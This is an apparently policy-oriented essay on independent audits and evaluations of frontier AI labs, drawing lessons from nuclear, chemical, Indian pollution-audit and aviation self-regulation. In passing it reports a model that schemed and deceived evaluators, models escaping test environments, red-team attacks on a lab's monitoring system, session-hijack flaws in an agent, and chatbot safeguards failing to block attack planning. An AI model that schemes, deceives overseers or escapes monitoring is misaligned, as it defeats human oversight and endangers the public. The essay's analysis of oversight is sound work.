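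In OpenAI's defence, it had planned on two days and invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. It had no legal duty to let them in, and METR thinks a narrow first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. A short study would be a fair start if a fuller one followed, and OpenAI has since allowed some of that further work. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. This covered part of what the August agreement had excluded, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a full account of why staff let the test continue.

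In a letter on Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, names the senator as Richard Blumenthal and reports that a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions. Unlike METR, a Senate committee can subpoena documents if a company refuses to answer, though it may lack the expertise to interpret them.

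### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 would make outside checks routine at the six companies that signed it. It has four layers: controls against dangerous behaviour by each company's models, an internal team that watches for risks and deals with them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the findings and the response. On paper, this fills a gap in METR's work by making particular people inside the company responsible for responding to an auditor's findings.

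The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
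| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. The auditors could point out gaps in the draft standards, but then they would be judging rules they had helped to write. The standards are also internal, so a company could set itself an easy one and pass. The company also only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

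The accord doesn't set a deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and keep its promise without receiving a report in 2027. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The task force used tougher language when it started work in October, telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A public reprimand from the White House could hurt a company that wants government contracts, so the promises may have some force even without a fine.

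Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't define independence. It doesn't specify who is qualified to do assessments or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise with either a thorough examination or a favourable report on a few controls that the auditor had helped design. Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, submit to independent quality checks and state in each report what they did not examine.

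Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter requirements would probably bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. But the criticism is still right, because without a definition, a company under deadline has good reason to choose a quick, agreeable auditor.

It is also unclear who will do the work. METR could not charge a fee without giving up its rule against taking company money, and years ago it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. Accounting and security firms have long experience with controls but less with frontier models. Desai points to one attempt to combine the two, a new service from the American accountants' professional body and a certification company called AIUC. It adds technical tests of AI agents to a standard security audit and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly testing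 is frequent for an audit, but a developer that releases models weeks apart could replace the tested model before the next round.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. For now, a company can use the accord to build a serious system of checks, but it can also comply by doing very little.

### Government testers

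Government institutes avoid some of these problems. Taxpayers fund them, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private tester would struggle to get. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can normally make a developer hand over an unreleased model, so they also rely on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI for assessment before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

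In August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials settled it at a meeting with the largest AI companies and kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The text was still secret a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

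Testers have good reason to keep their questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Those risks are a much weaker reason to hide the rules, such as which models companies should submit and what happens after a bad result. Without knowing the rules, the public can't tell whether a model passed a hard test, passed an easy one, or failed and was released anyway.

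Government investigators can also test AI products without asking the developers. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published the results of covert tests on popular AI products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the products could be used to create viable plans for attacks. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed to stop the investigators.

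The secrecy helped because no company could prepare for the test or limit its scope. But this method works only on products already on sale. It can't reveal a model escaping from a test inside a laboratory, and by the time investigators find a weakness, criminals may have found it too.

### When an outside finding changes a release

Documented cases in which an outside finding changed a release are rare. In the best-known case, from 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often in these tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even for internal use. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. However, Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests, so it might have done the same without Apollo.

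Outsiders more often change the safeguards. Also in 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse after the company gave it non-public access to them. These results suggest outsiders can be very useful when they find something specific and the repair is quick.

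Outside testers can also improve the developer's own tests. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to estimate the dangers of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. METR's list of its work mentions both its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Such advice is especially valuable before a company publishes a model's weights.

The government had a more visible effect on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in stages in June 2026 at the administration's request. But the request was political, and officials have not published a test result that explains it.

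In each of these cases the developer still made the decision, and there may be other cases that never became public. Outside testers often agree with the developer, as METR did that Claude version 5.1 posed a low risk in automated research. Agreement is useful if the testers could have found a problem, but much less useful if they saw only what the company had already checked.

### Matching access to the question

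One response is to make auditors state how much they could see. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, now leads a nonprofit that has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such labels would make it harder to present a few days' work as a full audit. They would also give companies a reason to allow auditors more access, since that could earn them a higher level.

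The right depth depends on the question, as the cases above show.

| What outsiders can examine | What they can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | Whether safeguards stop an ordinary user | GAO's covert tests |
| Internal models and their reasoning | What unreleased models can do and whether they deceive | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
| Monitoring systems, from inside | Whether staff would notice misbehaviour | METR's three weeks at Anthropic |
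| Training data and the models involved | Why a model misbehaved | The access METR sought after the attack |

Giving outside testers and auditors deeper access is more expensive and raises the risk of leaks, so it would make little sense to demand the deepest access for every minor update. It makes more sense after a serious incident, or when a developer says a model has reached the highest danger level.

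Labels do not oblige anyone to act, and lawmakers have begun to address this. California recently enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That bill and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act both rely on independent organisations to do the checking, so they would have to settle the questions about qualifications and conflicts of interest that the White House accord left open.

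The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the company's own staff used them widely, as METR has wanted since 2025, and the commerce secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. This comes closest to giving outsiders everything they need, provided the government can hire enough people who understand the models. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but for more than a year the government would have no evaluators of its own inside the companies to identify dangerous projects.

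## What self-policing achieved in other industries

Until Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act, American developers will mostly police themselves and choose their own auditors. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, Indian factories and airlines have all had similar arrangements. Some worked well and one may have made things worse, depending largely on what outsiders added.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

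In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the nuclear industry create its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes what followed, drawing on well over 100 interviews. Rees thought safety practices before the accident were appalling and self-regulation afterwards was a surprising success. The operators were "hostages" because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator help pay if an accident at someone else's plant causes very large damage. An operator can now owe up to a maximum of more than $150 million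 for each reactor it owns.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other operators, who know how a plant should run and where managers tend to cut corners. The team grades the plant, and INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

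The nuclear industry's self-policing combined its own expertise with the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

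It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, partly because the commission also tightened its own rules after the accident. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, so there are no non-members to compare the members with.

INPO did not prevent every serious lapse either. In 2002, more than 20 years after INPO was founded, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Lochbaum (2017) writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. OpenAI's executives gave a similar reason when two employees asked for better monitoring.

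Good self-policing may also tempt a regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If operators stop believing that the regulator will act, they can more easily ignore a bad grade from INPO.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

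Chemical companies also suffered for each other's accidents. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

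The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but at first no outsider had to check whether companies followed them. Each company assessed itself and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member but, when King and Lenox wrote, had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described this approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement.

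King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked, using the pollution reports that federal law requires factories to file. The data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, so that they could compare a paint factory with other paint factories instead of with a fertiliser plant.

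Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no statistically clear effect on how members compared with their sector. But few companies joined or left during the period, so this check could not reveal much.

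The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so the trade association could point to real progress even though its members were not leading it. Lenox credited the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

King and Lenox explain how weak performers can use membership to hide their poor performance. A dirty company gains more from a respectable label than a clean one does, so it has more reason to join. Once it joins, customers and campaigners find it harder to distinguish from other members, so it can relax its efforts. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent.

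The codes made this easier because they required activities rather than results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so in principle a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

AI safety frameworks that promise only to "consider" a pause have the same weakness. An AI company that causes an accident might likewise tell a court that it had signed the White House accord and followed common practice. Industry practice can become a standard that courts enforce, as Wildeford rightly says, but a low standard can protect a careless company.

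Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They relied on the fact that when a company joins, all its plants become members. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Plants like the one in Louisiana help to show what membership itself does.

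In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. After the correction, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5%. The plausible range for the main estimate, from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, included zero. Using a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two economists later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time.

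The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. This assumption is questionable for a company whose engineers work across several sites, though the statistical checks showed no sign of a problem. I have more confidence in the finding that the programme failed to reduce pollution than in the exact size of any increase.

Neither study covers the programme after 2001. In 2002 the association said it had replaced the old codes and added compulsory security measures, which outsiders would verify. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and to assess compliance impartially, often through third parties. Responsible Care did little of this in its first decade.

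### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Adding an auditor does not help much if the company can choose a lenient one. From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for false reports.

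In practice, factories could buy a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions under this arrangement for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched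 the engineers' more closely.

The researchers also had engineers repeat the auditors' readings at some factories under the old system, which showed how often the auditors were wrong. The table includes the results for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee for an audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
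| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced the other changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one.

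There was good reason to combine higher fees, rechecks and a lottery that assigned auditors to factories. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the extra money without auditing more honestly. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business. And if the lottery came without a proper fee, honest auditors would be unable to afford the work.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

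This pattern matches how the regulator punished violations. Closure notices and orders to cut off a factory's utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit. Factories responded to honest reports where they expected a serious penalty. The White House accord has no penalties, so even an honest auditor's report might change little.

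The accord also lets each AI company hire its own auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that the minimum qualifications Desai wants for AI auditors would not be enough alone. The independent quality checks Desai also wants are closer to what worked there. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, and AI companies could do something similar by paying into a fund that chose their auditors.

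A lottery would be less effective with very few auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three firms were qualified to audit a frontier developer, each developer would have a one in three chance of getting the firm it preferred. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so an assignment might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, such as audits of company accounts.

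Measurement is a bigger difficulty for AI audits. An engineer can recheck a pollution reading by returning to the same chimney and measuring the same pollutant. If an auditor falsifies five readings and engineers have a 20% chance of rechecking each one, they have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of rechecking at least one. Two honest AI auditors, however, could disagree about whether a model is scheming, and a third reading would not settle it. Rechecks could begin with the parts of an AI audit that are easier to repeat, such as whether monitors were running during a test and how quickly staff answered an alert.

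### Aviation's path to law

Wildeford is partly right that airlines' voluntary standards turned into federal rules. In December 1935 a group of airlines opened the first American centre for controlling air traffic between cities, in Newark, New Jersey, and the federal government took over such centres the following year.

But binding rules arrived much earlier than this account implies. In 1926, when passenger airlines had barely begun, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Industry leaders had asked for the law because they doubted that aviation could grow without it. Voluntary practice and law therefore developed together, so the history of aviation gives little support for waiting until an industry has settled its own standards.

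Voluntary reporting is still useful in industries regulated by law. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. AI companies could report models' escapes from test environments in the same way.

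Disasters also led to aviation regulation. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. Wildeford gives a similar example of a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford accepts that learning from accidents fails if the first major one is too large to recover from. It could still work for smaller AI accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, if investigators can find out what happened and lawmakers act quickly.

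### An INPO for AI developers

The oil industry shows how hard it is to copy the nuclear model where companies compete. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending an oil industry version of INPO. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* favoured self-policing for oil drilling but identified obstacles. Drilling methods vary more than nuclear plants do, companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and competition law makes joint action riskier for oil companies than for regulated utilities. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that only 26 utilities owned America's power reactors, on 66 sites, whereas the oil industry had far more companies and projects.

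The AI industry has an advantage here, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Six signed the White House accord, and in a group that small, members can notice when one of them is not doing its share.

Rivalry between AI developers would cause more trouble. According to King and Lenox, regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without threatening its business. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training methods would learn things worth billions of dollars. Inspections of AI companies would probably need to use inspectors who work for no developer, or cover only subjects such as monitoring and computer security. The companies might also need the exemption from competition law that Amodei asked for.

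It is also less clear that one AI developer's accident would hurt the others. A terrible accident could bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller one might send the careless company's customers to its rivals. Much of the harm could fall on people outside the industry. King and Lenox make a similar point about chemical companies, which joined together to protect their reputation rather than the air and water. A trade association can improve its members' reputation through publicity while they continue to pollute.

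Lawmakers could give AI developers more reason to care about each other's safety by copying the nuclear industry's rule on shared costs. Suppose each of ten developers had to pay $5 billion towards any disaster that one of them caused. If inspections cut a careless company's yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, each of the others would save an expected $50 million a year, so they would have good reason to help pay for the inspections. The ten payments would total $50 billion, which would cover an ordinary accident but only 0.5% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

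Nuclear operators also need the government's permission to run their plants, so a warning from INPO is hard to dismiss. American AI developers need no such permission to train a model or use it internally. Even a well-designed industry body could currently do little more than embarrass a member that ignored it, unless the member also broke the law. The proposals in Congress to let the government block dangerous models would partly fill this gap.
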